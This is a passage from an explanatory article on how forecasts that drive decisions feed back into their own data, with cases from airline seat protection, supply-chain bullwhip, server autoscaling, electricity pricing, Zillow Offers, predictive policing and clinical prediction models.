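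Lambert and colleagues left out how each new controller changes the data for the next model, so that they could study the mismatch on its own. Lippi simulated a single joint. In a robot with several joints, the movement of one disturbs the others, and he expects this to make errors in the network's parameters more damaging.

The simulated systems also follow fixed rules. The race track stays the same however badly the kart drives, and the joint doesn't adapt to its controller. At a real company, customers change their behaviour when forecasts affect prices or stock, and staff can overrule an order that looks absurd.

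## What happened in systems that allocate capacity, stock and seats

Airlines, shops, cloud providers and grid operators act on forecasts every day, but few of them publish what happened as a result. Rostami-Tabar, Greene and colleagues (2025), who interviewed 21 experts for *Good intentions, unintended consequences*, suggest that researchers know little about the harms of forecasting partly because so much of it is done in private. Researchers can measure how much companies' orders vary because public companies publish accounts. Evidence on airline seats comes mainly from models of what airlines do, and evidence on servers and house buying comes largely from the companies themselves.

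### Airline seats

An airline that sells the same seats at two fares has to decide how many to hold back for customers who will pay the higher one. If the fares are 100 and 60, holding back one more seat gives up an almost certain 60 for a chance of 100, which is worthwhile only if the chance of selling the seat at full fare is above 60%. Airlines commonly apply this reasoning, known as Littlewood's rule, to a forecast of full-fare demand based on past full-fare sales. At these fares, if the standard deviation of full-fare demand is about 40% of its average, an airline following the rule holds back enough seats to meet about 90% of average full-fare demand.

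In *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2006) showed that full-fare sales, protected seats and revenue can all keep falling if an airline makes wrong assumptions about its customers, such as the usual one that each customer wants one particular fare. Suppose a flight has 100 seats and 100 flexible customers, who would all pay 100 but will buy at 60 while cheap tickets last. If the airline protects 40 seats for full-fare customers, it sells 60 tickets at 60 and then 40 at 100, and earns 7,600. If it then protects 90% of the previous flight's full-fare sales on each later flight, full-fare sales and revenue keep falling.

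| Flight | Seats protected and sold at 100 | Seats sold at 60 | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 60 | 7,600 |
| 2 | 36 | 64 | 7,440 |
| 3 | 32.4 | 67.6 | 7,296 |
| 11 | 13.9 | 86.1 | 6,558 |
| 31 | 1.7 | 98.3 | 6,068 |

Every flight is full, and the forecasts become more accurate. If the airline expects each flight to match the last one's full-fare sales, its forecast is 4 seats too high on the second flight but only about 1.5 too high on the eleventh. This is the retraining recursion with a feedback strength β of 0.9 and no fixed part, so the forecasts settle at zero. The airline then protects no seats for full-fare customers, which makes its forecast of no full-fare sales correct. Revenue approaches 6,000, although protecting every seat would earn 10,000 from the same customers. The airline can't detect this lost revenue from its sales records, because full-fare sales in this example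 never exceed the number of protected seats.

An earlier conference paper with the same title, by Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004), simulated a less extreme case. A flight has 100 seats and fares of 1 and 0.7. On average, 50 customers who buy only discount tickets arrive first, then 50 flexible customers, then 50 who buy only at full fare. The airline's model leaves out the flexible customers and assumes 75 of each other type. The best policy protects 95 seats for full-fare customers, and a policy based on the airline's model would protect 70. But when the airline kept updating its protection level from observed full-fare sales, the level fell from 100 seats to the worst possible value in each of the paper's ten plotted runs.

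Expected revenue, calculated directly, is about 96.5 with 95 protected seats, 91 with 70, and 71 with none. The airline would therefore have earned much more by keeping its wrong model and ignoring the new data.

Without flexible customers, the rule can work. If discount customers never pay full fare and always book first, and the airline counts everyone who wants a full-fare seat, the number of protected seats doesn't affect that count. Airlines often adjust their sales records to include customers they turned away, but Kleywegt and colleagues show that this doesn't solve the problem, because flexible customers who bought a discount ticket are still missing from the record of full-fare demand.

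This evidence comes from a model that Kleywegt and colleagues call stylised, not from measurements of practice. They say that some practitioners know about the effect and that Boyd and co-authors had already demonstrated it by simulation in 2001, but they give no figures for a real airline's losses.

### Stock and the bullwhip effect

A shop's forecasts can disturb its suppliers even if its customers never react to them. In the book chapter *The Bullwhip Effect*, Chen, Drezner and colleagues retell how Procter & Gamble executives noticed that shoppers bought Pampers nappies at a fairly constant rate, but retailers' orders fluctuated and the orders that reached the company fluctuated even more. The executives named this the bullwhip effect.

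Suppose a shop normally sells 100 packs a day, and an order takes two days to arrive. The shop forecasts daily sales by averaging the last four days. Every day it orders enough to bring its stock, including packs on the way, up to two days of forecast sales. One day it sells 120. The average rises by 5, so the target stock rises by 10, and the shop orders 130 packs. Four days later the 120 drops out of the average, the target falls by 10, and the shop orders only 90. Orders therefore varied by 40 packs when sales had varied by only 20.

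In *Quantifying the Bullwhip Effect in a Simple Supply Chain*, Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000) calculated how large this amplification must be. If sales in different periods are independent, the variance of orders divided by the variance of sales is at least

1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²,

where L is the number of periods an order takes to arrive and p is the number of past periods in the moving average. For L = 2 and p = 4, the ratio is 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. The standard deviation of orders is then about 58% larger than that of sales.

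The formula follows from the two ways each day's sales affect orders. When a day enters the average, the shop replaces what it sold and also adjusts its target, which adds 1 + L/p times that day's sales to the order. When the day leaves the average, the order falls by L/p times those sales. If sales are independent from day to day, the variance ratio is the sum of the squares of these two multipliers.

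Michna (2014), in *The Bullwhip Effect in the AR(1) Demand Structure*, showed that the formula is exact for a shop that doesn't re-estimate its safety stock, the extra stock it keeps against unexpected demand. Re-estimating safety stock from recent forecast errors adds more variation, which is why Chen and colleagues present the formula as a lower bound. The amplification is smaller if high sales tend to follow high sales. When the correlation between sales in successive periods is 0.9, the bound for L = 2 and p = 4 falls from 2.5 to about 1.5.

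A longer average also reduces the amplification. Averaging over 20 days instead of 4 would lower the bound to 1.22, although the shop would take longer to notice a lasting change in sales. If the shop never changed its target stock, its orders would equal its sales and there would be no amplification. Chen and colleagues assume that the shop can return excess stock for free, so orders can be negative, but they report that this assumption had little effect on the results in their simulations.

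The amplification grows further up the supply chain. If the manufacturer applies the same rule to the shop's orders, again with L = 2 and p = 4, the variance of the manufacturer's orders is about 7.4 times that of the shop's sales. This is more than 2.5 × 2.5, or 6.25, because the shop's forecasting method has already distorted the orders that the manufacturer has to forecast, so they are no longer independent of one another.

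### What company and industry data show

Measurements from company and industry accounts are more mixed than the formula suggests. *In Search of the Bullwhip Effect* (Cachon, Randall and Schmidt, 2007) compared the variance of incoming goods with the variance of sales in US industries. Wholesale industries amplified variation, while retail industries and most manufacturing industries generally did not. *Information Transmission and the Bullwhip Effect* (Bray and Mendelson, 2012) measured the bullwhip effect in 4,689 public US companies from 1974 to 2008 and found it in about two-thirds.

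| Measurement | Seasonal changes included | Seasonal changes removed |
|---|---|---|
| Industries that amplify, from Cachon and colleagues | 39 of 75 | 61 of 75 |
| Industries whose companies amplify on average, from Bray and Mendelson | 26 of 31 | 30 of 31 |

Companies can predict seasonal changes in demand and plan for them. A toymaker can spread production over the year and build up stock for Christmas, so its production varies less than its sales. Cachon and colleagues found that highly seasonal industries tended to smooth changes in demand this way, while industries with little seasonality tended to amplify them.

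In Bray and Mendelson's data, the average amplification was 15.8% of the variance of demand and the median was 6.7%. The standard deviation across companies was nearly three times the average, and 35% of companies showed no amplification. Bray and Mendelson point out that case studies may make amplification look more common than it is, since researchers are more likely to write about a company that shows it.

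These percentages are far below the 150% in the worked example, partly because the accounts are quarterly. Over 90 days, most of the extra packs the shop orders on some days are offset by smaller orders four days later, so the variance of its quarterly orders is only about 1.07 times that of its quarterly sales. For a shop that follows the same rule week by week, the ratio over 13 weeks is about 1.46. Quarterly accounts can therefore hide strong day-to-day amplification. The textbook *Operations & Supply Chain Management* (2025) likewise describes the bullwhip effect as almost inevitable for individual products, though it may not appear in company-wide figures.

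The measurements also don't establish how much of the effect comes from forecasting. Chen and colleagues list other causes, including ordering in large batches, temporary price cuts, and shops inflating their orders because they expect the supplier to ration a scarce product. Bray and Mendelson found that, with seasonal changes removed, 30% of the amplification came from changes in demand that companies knew about more than three quarters in advance, so managers reacting to the latest sales figure can't explain that part.

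Amplification isn't always a mistake either. In Bray and Mendelson's model, a company minimises its costs by amplifying variations in demand if having the wrong amount of stock is expensive compared with changing production. Predictable variation also harms suppliers less. If a shop orders 200 packs every second week and none in between, its orders vary a lot, but its supplier can plan for them exactly.

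Some researchers compare how hard orders and sales are to forecast, instead of how much they vary. *Binomial Smoothing for Inventory and Information Control in Supply Chains* (2026) cites work showing that the same ordering policy can amplify fluctuations in sales by one measure and dampen them by the other. According to *Deepbullwhip* (2026), the measure based on forecast errors correlates more strongly with inventory costs.

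None of these studies measures how much damage bad forecasts did to a particular company. Rostami-Tabar and colleagues report that a data scientist at Google said flawed forecasts contributed to the collapse of Target Canada, which lost $2.1 billion and closed 133 stores. This is one person's explanation after the event, and it doesn't separate the effect of the forecasts from other causes.

### Servers

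In April, the database company MongoDB (2026) described how it built a system that forecasts demand and resizes servers in advance. Its cloud service, Atlas, runs each customer's database on a group of servers called a replica set. In 2023, Atlas resized a replica set only after a few minutes of overload or a few hours of underload, and only by one size at a time. Since resizing takes several minutes, MongoDB wanted to start before a spike in demand arrived.

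MongoDB's engineers chose to forecast quantities that customers determine, such as queries per second and the number of connections. They did not forecast processor load from its own history, because moving a database to larger servers would remove the spike they had predicted. They assumed that changing server size would not affect the customer-driven quantities, but acknowledge that this assumption sometimes fails because an overloaded server slows down the customer's queries.

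The prototype divided the work into separate parts:

- The forecasters predicted the customer's demand. One used several weeks of history to find daily and weekly patterns, and the system trusted it only when its recent errors were small. Another extended the trend of the last hour or two.
- The estimator predicted how heavily a given demand would load servers of a given size. MongoDB trained it on 25 million past observations.
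- The planner chose the cheapest size that would keep the predicted processor load at or below 75% for the next 15 minutes.

In one of MongoDB's examples, the same demand is expected to load one size of server to 90% and the next size up to 60%. The planner therefore has a forecast for each action it might take, unlike the controller in the ten-server example.

Customers' habits limited the forecasters, because only about a quarter of replica sets had a strong daily pattern and about a third had a weak one. For the rest, the system had to rely on short-term trends, and extending the recent trend beat repeating the last observation 68% of the time. MongoDB concluded that short-term trends were often a better guide than daily and weekly cycles.

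The estimator was a larger obstacle, because MongoDB can't see its customers' queries or data. The estimator's error was below 7% for about 45% of replica sets. It was less accurate for another 42%, but still useful in extreme cases. The engineers excluded the remaining 13% from predictive scaling.

A system that forecasts queries still needs to know how load responds to server size. The estimator learned that relation from sizes that customers and the old scaling system had chosen. If customers with unusually demanding queries tend to choose large servers, for example, large servers will look less powerful in the records than they are. The unrecorded advertising campaign made added capacity look useless in the same way.

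MongoDB took the histories of 10,000 randomly chosen replica sets, trained the prototype on part of each, and tested it on the rest. It estimated that the prototype would have kept processor load closer to its target and saved 9 cents an hour for the average replica set, or roughly $790 a year. MongoDB calculated this saving from past data and did not measure it with the prototype controlling live replica sets.

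Replaying history is more informative for choosing server sizes than for allocating airline seats. If server size doesn't affect demand, an engineer can use the recorded queries to calculate what would have happened with a different size. The replay is least reliable for hours when a server was overloaded, because the recorded queries then understate demand, just as full-fare sales understate the number of people willing to pay full fare. The replay also depends on the estimator for the processor load on any size the customer wasn't using.

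MongoDB began introducing predictive scaling to customers in November 2025, with new code and different algorithms. The production version only scales servers up. The older system, which reacts to measured load, scales them back down after a few hours of low use. An underestimate of demand therefore can't shrink a customer's servers, while an overestimate leaves them too large for a few hours.

This caution also means that the 9-cent estimate doesn't apply to the product, because the prototype could also save money by scaling down early. MongoDB's *Features for Atlas Scalability* adds that the predictive system handles only recurring patterns, and advises customers to add capacity themselves before a product launch or other one-off event. MongoDB's account is useful evidence of how a company designed such a system, but it reports no results from the production version.

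### Electricity prices

MongoDB could treat demand as roughly independent of its scaling decisions because customers don't send fewer queries when it resizes their servers. But electricity customers change how much they use if the grid operator's demand forecast sets the price they pay. *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing* (Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter, 2011) analyses what happens when an operator passes wholesale prices directly on to consumers.

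The operator in the model knows what generators charge but not how consumers will respond to a price. In the simplest version, the operator forecasts that demand in the next interval will equal demand in the last one, and sets the price at the cost of generating the last unit needed. If the forecast is too high, the price is too high and people use less electricity. The next forecast is then too low, so the price falls and people use more.

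Whether these swings die out depends on two elasticities. The price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which consumption falls when the price rises by 1%, and the price elasticity of supply is the percentage by which production rises. Suppose the supply elasticity is 0.5 and the price starts 10% above the level that balances the market. If the demand elasticity is 0.25, consumption is about 2.5% too low. Generators will produce that smaller amount at a price about 5% too low, which becomes the next price. The price after that is about 2.5% too high, and the swings fade. If the demand elasticity is 0.6, the price is about 10% too high, then 12% too low, then 14.4% too high, and the swings grow.

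Roozbehani and colleagues prove that prices settle if the ratio of demand elasticity to supply elasticity stays below 1 at every price. In percentage terms, the feedback strength β is the negative of this ratio, so the condition matches the one for repeated retraining. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and prices may become unstable if the ratio exceeds 1. They get the same equation when the operator announces prices only after people have used the electricity and consumers expect each price to equal the last.

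If the operator smooths the forecast by averaging demand over the last two intervals, the swings in the second example fade, even though the ratio is 1.2. Near the balancing price, this method works for ratios up to 2. Batteries and devices that respond automatically to prices let consumers help balance the grid, but they also make demand more elastic. This raises the ratio and can make prices more volatile.

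This result is theoretical and comes from a model that leaves out congested power lines and limits on generators' capacity. Roozbehani and colleagues conclude that designers need to check whether a pricing scheme is stable before introducing it.

### Batteries that react to the same signal

Belgium's grid operator publishes a price every minute to encourage companies to depart from their planned supply or consumption when that would help balance the grid. If too many companies react to the same price, they turn a shortage of power into a surplus, or the reverse. *Herd Behavior in Decentralized Balancing Models* (Bruninx, Karimi Madahi and colleagues, 2026) simulates this by adding batteries to Belgian market data from 2023. The batteries charge when the price falls below one threshold and discharge when it rises above another. This rule doesn't account for the batteries' own effect on the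 price.

With 200 megawatts of these batteries, the cost of balancing the grid fell by about 12.5%. Beyond that capacity, the cost rose, and from 450 megawatts it was higher than without the batteries. The operator had to pay other suppliers to correct the overshoots. Battery owners still made a profit at that point, although less per megawatt than before, so they had no financial reason to stop.

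The swings happened from minute to minute and largely cancelled out over the 15-minute periods that determine payments. In the simulation, adding batteries clearly increased the one-minute imbalances but hardly changed the distribution of 15-minute imbalances. An operator who looked only at the 15-minute figures would miss the problem.

The market data are real, but the batteries' reactions are simulated. The simulation also leaves out the sharing of reserves with neighbouring countries and adjusts reserves once a minute, while the Belgian operator adjusts them every four seconds. The figures of 200 and 450 megawatts are therefore not safe limits for a real grid.

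The Dutch grid operator TenneT tried to deal with a similar problem. It publishes data on the balancing power it is using, which companies use to forecast the price they will pay or receive for an imbalance. According to Spectral, an energy-technology vendor, TenneT increasingly had to correct the grid in both directions within the same settlement period. It temporarily raised the publication delay from 2 minutes to 5 in response. Spectral's data for 2023 to 2025 show that two-way corrections were just as frequent with the longer delay. TenneT reversed the change and started adjusting its own dispatch algorithm instead.

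This intervention was made in a working loop, but it doesn't show that the delay had no effect. Spectral notes that many companies with small assets entered the market and that TenneT joined a European platform for sharing reserves, which affected prices. These changes could have hidden an improvement. A longer delay can also have opposing effects, since it may discourage some companies from reacting but make the rest react to older information.

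Other countries are considering the same trade-off. Energiforsk's *Publication of price information for balancing markets close to real time* (2026), a Swedish study, weighs the risk that companies overreact to faster price information against the lower costs and greater flexibility it could bring.

### The closure of Zillow Offers

Zillow's house buying is the best-known case of a company blaming its forecasts for large losses. The US property website began buying homes in 2018 to renovate and resell, and it based its offers on forecasts of resale prices. In October 2021 it stopped signing new purchase contracts, citing a backlog of work. In November it said it would close the business, Zillow Offers, and cut about a quarter of its staff.

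Zillow reported that it had written down the value of its homes by $304 million for the third quarter, because it had bought homes for more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said house prices had been far harder to forecast than the company had anticipated. The losses are well documented, but their cause is disputed.

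Forecast error alone could have caused Zillow's losses. US house prices rose rapidly in the first half of 2021, and growth then slowed. A model that projected continued rapid growth would have overestimated resale prices everywhere. The housing market, rather than Zillow's purchases, would have caused this distribution shift.

Another explanation is that sellers accepted mainly the offers that were too high. Suppose the algorithm can't tell a group of houses apart, and its estimates are equally likely to be $20,000 too high or $20,000 too low. Zillow offers what it estimates, and the owners know what their houses are worth, so only those with high offers accept. The estimates are right on average across all offers, but Zillow pays $20,000 too much for every house it buys. The effect is the same as in the optimizer's curse, except that the sellers, rather than the controller, select the overestimates.

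Selection alone doesn't explain why the losses appeared so suddenly, since sellers could refuse low offers in earlier quarters too. But a boom can hide the overpayment that selection causes. If Zillow pays $320,000 for a house worth $300,000 and prices rise by 2% a month, the house is worth about $325,000 after four months. The overpayment becomes visible only when prices stop rising. The two explanations are therefore compatible, and a buyer can't judge its estimates by resale profits alone during a boom.

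Management decisions may also have contributed. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2021 that Zillow had raised its offers to win more homes. Any such increase would have led Zillow to overpay even if its forecasts had been accurate. A backlog of renovations would have made matters worse by delaying sales, because Zillow would have had to forecast further ahead. None of these explanations requires the forecasts to have changed house prices, so the case is weak evidence for self-fulfilling or self-defeating forecasts.

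The offers that sellers refused could help separate forecast error from selection. If the model wrongly forecast that prices would keep rising, it would also have overestimated the later sale prices of the homes whose owners refused. If selection was the main cause, its estimates would have been too low for those homes and too high for the ones Zillow bought. Outsiders can't make this comparison from Zillow's accounts, which cover only the homes it bought.

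## What happened in policing and medicine

Police records have a gap like the one in Zillow's accounts, because officers discover many crimes only where they patrol. When police use a forecast to choose where to patrol, the forecast affects which crimes they record, and the patrols may also prevent some crimes. Hospital records do show what happened to patients after a warning, but the warning may have changed the outcome.

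### Drug crime in Oakland

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac applied predictive policing software to drug crime in Oakland, California. They used an algorithm that PredPol, one of the largest US vendors, had published. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give its formula, which borrows from models of earthquake aftershocks. The forecast rate of crime in a location is

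μ + the sum of θω·e^(−ω·age) over all crimes already recorded there,

where μ is the location's baseline rate and age is the number of days since each crime. θ is the number of further crimes expected to follow each recorded one, and ω sets how quickly that effect fades. If ω is 0.1, the effect halves about every week. Crimes that nobody records do not enter the formula.

Lum and Isaac estimated drug use without police data by combining a national health survey with a simulated population that matched Oakland's demographics. By this estimate, drug use was fairly even across the city. But police records for 2010 showed about 200 times as many drug arrests in two clusters of mostly non-white, low-income neighbourhoods as in areas outside them.

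When Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm for each day of 2011, it mostly flagged places that the police records already over-represented. Police following the forecasts would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in the two groups. Oakland's officers never acted on these forecasts, so the disparity came from the existing records and isn't evidence of feedback.

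A second simulation added feedback. Whenever the algorithm flagged a location, Lum and Isaac increased the crimes observed there that day by 20% and included the extra crimes in later training data. The gap between forecasts for flagged and unflagged locations grew larger than in the original run. Lum and Isaac assumed the 20% increase without measuring what Oakland's officers would have found. The fixed percentage also limits the feedback, because even a location flagged every day would have only 20% more recorded crime than before. A runaway feedback loop requires officers to keep discovering more crime as patrols increase.

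The estimate assumes that people use drugs at home, and critics objected that they don't always do so. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, Lum replies that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession, and that the feedback result doesn't depend on where drug use happens. PredPol objected that it doesn't forecast drug crime, and told Mic, in *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that officers can enforce drug laws selectively. This objection limits what the study shows about PredPol's customers, but in making it PredPol also concedes that drug records are a poor basis for forecasts.

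### Two districts and an urn

Ensign and colleagues model how a runaway feedback loop can arise in predictive policing. In their model, one officer covers two districts, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for each incident recorded in A and a black ball for each one recorded in B.

1. Draw a ball at random and send the officer to the district of that colour.
2. Put the ball back.
3. If the officer discovers a crime, add another ball of the same colour.
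4. Repeat the next day.

Suppose the true crime rates are equal. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split of patrols between the districts is equally likely, so the officer may end up spending 90% of the time in one of them. If the urn starts with 609 red balls and 379 black ones, the split will stay close to the initial 62% to 38%, and the officer's discoveries will seem to confirm a difference in crime that doesn't exist. The feedback stops new data from correcting the initial bias, although it doesn't enlarge it.

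If the rates differ even slightly, the district with more crime eventually gets all the patrols. In an example from Ensign and colleagues, each visit has a 10% chance of discovering a crime in A and an 11% chance in B. An accurate forecaster would send 52% of patrols to B, but in the urn model B's share tends to 100%. B's share of the new balls is slightly larger than its share of the urn, which raises its share of later patrols.

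This can take an extremely long time. In the 10% and 11% example, the ratio of red to black balls halves only when the number of black balls has grown 2,048-fold (2¹¹). If each district starts with 100 balls, the officer has to make about 2.9 million visits before A's share of patrols falls from a half to a third. At one visit a day, that takes nearly 8,000 years. So although the theorem shows where the loop eventually leads, a police force may never see that result.

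Patrols concentrate in one district faster when crime rates differ more between districts and when old incidents lose weight sooner. Ensign and colleagues simulated the two Oakland districts with the most recorded incidents, using Lum and Isaac's estimates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day. Each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing each day, because PredPol also gives old crimes less weight. Over 1,000 days, the busier district's share of patrols approached 100%, although it had only 57% of the crime. A calculation that ignores chance variation gives it about 93% of patrols on the last day, compared with 70% if no balls disappear.

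Residents also report crimes, whether or not an officer is nearby. Ensign and colleagues give these reports an adjustable weight and assume that residents report crime at its true rate. Solving their equation gives these long-run shares of patrols for the busier district.

| Weight on residents' reports | Rates of 10% and 11% | Oakland rates of 3.69 and 2.82 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
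| 10% | 62% | 78% |
| 50% | 54% | 60% |
| All | 52% | 57% |

Even a small weight on reports prevents a complete takeover, and with a 50% weight, the remaining error in the Oakland example is about three percentage points. But if residents of one district distrust the police and report fewer crimes, giving reports more weight makes that bias worse.

### Reweighting what patrols discover

The urn model fails because it counts discoveries without adjusting for how often the officer patrolled each district. Ensign and colleagues correct this by drawing a second ball after each discovery and adding a new ball only if the two colours differ. A discovered incident then enters the records with a probability equal to the other district's share of patrols.

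Suppose the officer makes 900 visits to A and 100 to B, and each visit has a 10% chance of finding a crime. On average, the officer records 90 incidents in A and 10 in B. The correction keeps 10% of A's incidents and 90% of B's, leaving nine from each. If B's rate is 11% instead, the officer records 11 incidents there and the correction keeps 9.9, so the ratio of A's incidents to B's is 9 to 9.9, which matches the true rates of 10% and 11%.

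This version discards most of the data. An analyst can instead keep every incident and divide each district's count by the probability of a patrol there, which gives 90/0.9 = 100 for A and 10/0.1 = 100 for B. Survey statisticians use the same method, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, when some people are more likely than others to be in a sample. The correction applies only to discovered incidents, because residents' reports don't depend on patrols in this model.

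Ensign and colleagues also tested the correction on PredPol's algorithm by filtering only its training data. They ran each simulation 300 times, with each run covering a year. With unfiltered data, the share of patrols varied widely between runs and didn't settle at the true share of crime. With filtered data, it still fluctuated a lot, but around the true share.

The correction only works if every district gets some patrols. If the officer visits B once in 1,000 days, a single discovery there counts as 1,000, and if the officer never visits B, no weight can recover its crime rate. The correction also assumes that a patrol is as likely to discover a crime in one district as in the other. If officers make twice as many drug searches per visit in A, the corrected records will still show about twice as much crime there, even if the districts have the same amount of crime. Ensign and colleagues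 acknowledge that the correction might not work when discoveries and reports don't track true crime.

### The Los Angeles trial

A field experiment in Los Angeles tested the same kind of algorithm on real police patrols. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) reported its effect on crime, and *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed the arrests. The Markup (2021), a news organisation, describes the arrest study as research by PredPol's founders.

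Three police divisions took part between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, the algorithm and a human crime analyst separately chose 20 boxes of 500 by 500 feet. A random draw then decided which map officers received, and officers didn't know whether the algorithm or the analyst had produced it. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, which victims usually report themselves.

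The ethnic mix of arrests hardly changed. After adjustment for the number of days in each condition, Black people made up 41.0% of arrests on days with analysts' maps and 40.6% on days with the algorithm's. The shares for Latino people were 45.2% and 46.0%, respectively. A test across the three divisions found no significant difference in the ethnic mix (p = 0.70). Total arrests didn't change significantly in any division.

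But only about 3% of arrests on analyst days and 6% on algorithm days took place inside the boxes, so even a large change in how officers behaved there would barely affect the division totals. Within the boxes, arrests rose from 169 on analyst days to 326 on algorithm days, and arrests of Black people rose from 82 to 182. The change in ethnic mix was again not significant (p = 0.40), but with so few arrests the test could have missed a substantial difference.

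Brantingham and colleagues attribute the extra arrests to the algorithm's greater accuracy, since its boxes also contained about twice as many reported crimes. Arrests per crime fell from 14.9% to 8.5% in one division and didn't change significantly in the other two. They acknowledge that they didn't measure stops or searches and can't tell whether arrests were already biased under both kinds of map. They compared the algorithm with analysts' judgement, so the comparison would show no difference if both had the same bias.

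The trial was also poorly suited to detecting feedback through retraining. Officers in each division alternated between the two kinds of map, so crimes recorded on any day could enter the data for later forecasts of both kinds. The randomisation can show the immediate effect of a day's map, but not a bias that builds up in the shared records over months.

The Oakland and Los Angeles results are compatible because the studies used different kinds of crime data. In Oakland, Lum and Isaac used drug incidents, many of which were recorded only because an officer found them. The Los Angeles algorithm used crimes that victims reported, and the urn model also predicts much weaker feedback for such data. Brantingham and colleagues say that pessimism may be justified if police forecast discretionary crimes or arrests instead.

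The trial also gives some evidence of deterrence, which would make β negative. At the average amount of patrol time, crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and 3.5% with the analysts'. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website, presents the 7.4% as a significant reduction compared with analysts' maps, but Brantingham and colleagues say the estimates are too imprecise to conclude that the algorithm did better. If patrols prevent burglaries, successful forecasts will look too high, and retraining will move patrols elsewhere.

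### Clinical warnings that prevent what they predict

Lenert, Matheny and Walsh (2019) argue in *Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* that models whose warnings prompt the most effective treatment will appear to degrade fastest, as in the heart attack example.

*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* describes the size of this effect with two quantities. The intervention frequency is the added probability that a patient gets treatment because of an alert, and the effectiveness is the probability that treatment prevents the bad outcome. Suppose a model raises alerts for 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. With a frequency of 80% and an effectiveness of 50%, treatment prevents 40 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 16 of those cases, so the share of alerts followed by deterioration drops from 40% to 24%.

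Retraining on such records can make a model worse. In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (2023), Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated this with data from 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. The models predicted death or acute kidney injury within five days of admission (ACP Internist, *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time*, 2023). The researchers varied how often clinicians followed the models' recommendations and how well the treatments worked.

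They held sensitivity, the share of deaths the model warns of, at 90%. They then measured specificity, the share of survivors for whom it raises no alarm.

| Simulated use | Result |
|---|---|
| A hospital uses a mortality model, then retrains it once | The model loses 9% to 39% of its specificity |
| A hospital uses a kidney injury model, then builds a mortality model | The mortality model loses 8% to 15% of its specificity |
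| A hospital uses both models at once | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

If a model starts with a specificity of 80%, a 39% relative loss lowers it to about 49%, and the share of survivors who trigger false alarms rises from 20% to 51%. Successful treatment helps explain the loss. When clinicians save patients with dangerous symptoms, those symptoms become associated with survival in the records, and a model retrained on those records assigns them a lower risk of death. To keep catching 90% of deaths, the hospital has to lower the alert threshold, which also flags more patients who would have survived.

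Preventing kidney injury can also prevent deaths. When clinicians act on a kidney injury model's forecasts, a mortality model can therefore lose accuracy even if they never act on its own forecasts. If a hospital monitors each model separately, the mortality model's developers would not find the cause in the record of its alerts.

Vaid and colleagues found no updating method that worked in every case, and suggest that hospitals may have to record when clinicians use a model. Lenert and colleagues warn that refitting may not be the best response. Vaid and colleagues' simulation started from real patients, but they had to assume how clinicians would respond and how well treatment would work, which hospitals rarely know in advance. The figures are therefore possible losses, not estimates of what happened at either hospital. The simulation also tested only models that make yes-or-no predictions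 from tables of admission data.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the self-fulfilling forecasts that van Amsterdam and colleagues analysed. A hospital offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% forecast chance of survival. A model forecasts a 9% chance for stem-cell transplant patients with severe lung failure. They die without ECMO, so the retrained model forecasts 0%. If ECMO later improves enough to save some of these patients, the hospital's records will never show it.

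### Other reasons why clinical models drift

A model's accuracy can fall after deployment for reasons other than feedback. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) point out that patient populations, treatments and methods of recording data all change over time. For example, if a hospital starts recording mild kidney injuries that it used to leave out, a model that predicts kidney injury will seem to underestimate risk even if nobody reads its forecasts.

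*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* describes a model that became less accurate even though nobody used its forecasts to make decisions. The model was trained on emergency department data from 2016 and 2017, then tested on records from 2018 to 2023. Its average error in predicting the number of beds needed per day rose from 0.04 to 7.42, and its performance deteriorated mainly between 2020 and 2022, during the Covid-19 pandemic. A hospital that had started using such a model in 2020 might have blamed the decline on its own use of the forecasts.

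The model's AUC, which measures only how well it ranks patients, averaged 0.875 over those six years, slightly higher than the 0.860 in training. Retraining every six months raised the average to 0.893. Retraining can help when outside changes cause the drift, but it did harm in Vaid and colleagues' simulations. An operator therefore has to know why a model's performance has declined before choosing a remedy.

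Comparisons of real deployments don't establish why a model's performance fell. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* reports a modest but statistically significant fall in the AUC of a model that predicts death after surgery. Clinicians used the model's output in only some cases during a pilot. The original data included inpatients and outpatients, while the later study covered only inpatients. Outpatients are usually at low risk, so removing them leaves patients whose risks are more alike and harder to rank. The AUC could therefore have fallen without any feedback.

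*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* found a larger gap between independent and vendor-reported accuracy for models from Epic, which sells electronic health records software. Epic's end-of-life model had an AUC of 0.76 in independent studies, compared with 0.89 in Epic's own figures. Its model for predicting missed appointments had an AUC of 0.61 in independent studies, compared with 0.77 in Epic's figures. Phone calls to patients the model flagged could reduce its apparent accuracy, but so could differences between the patients studied or optimistic testing by Epic. The comparison can't show which of these explains the gap.

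Evidence on patients' outcomes is also limited. *Artificial intelligence based predictive models for early sepsis detection*, a review of models for intensive care, found that only a few studies had tested a model in clinical workflows or measured its effect on patients. Most reported the AUC, and some left out the number of alerts the model would raise.

### Designs that can isolate feedback

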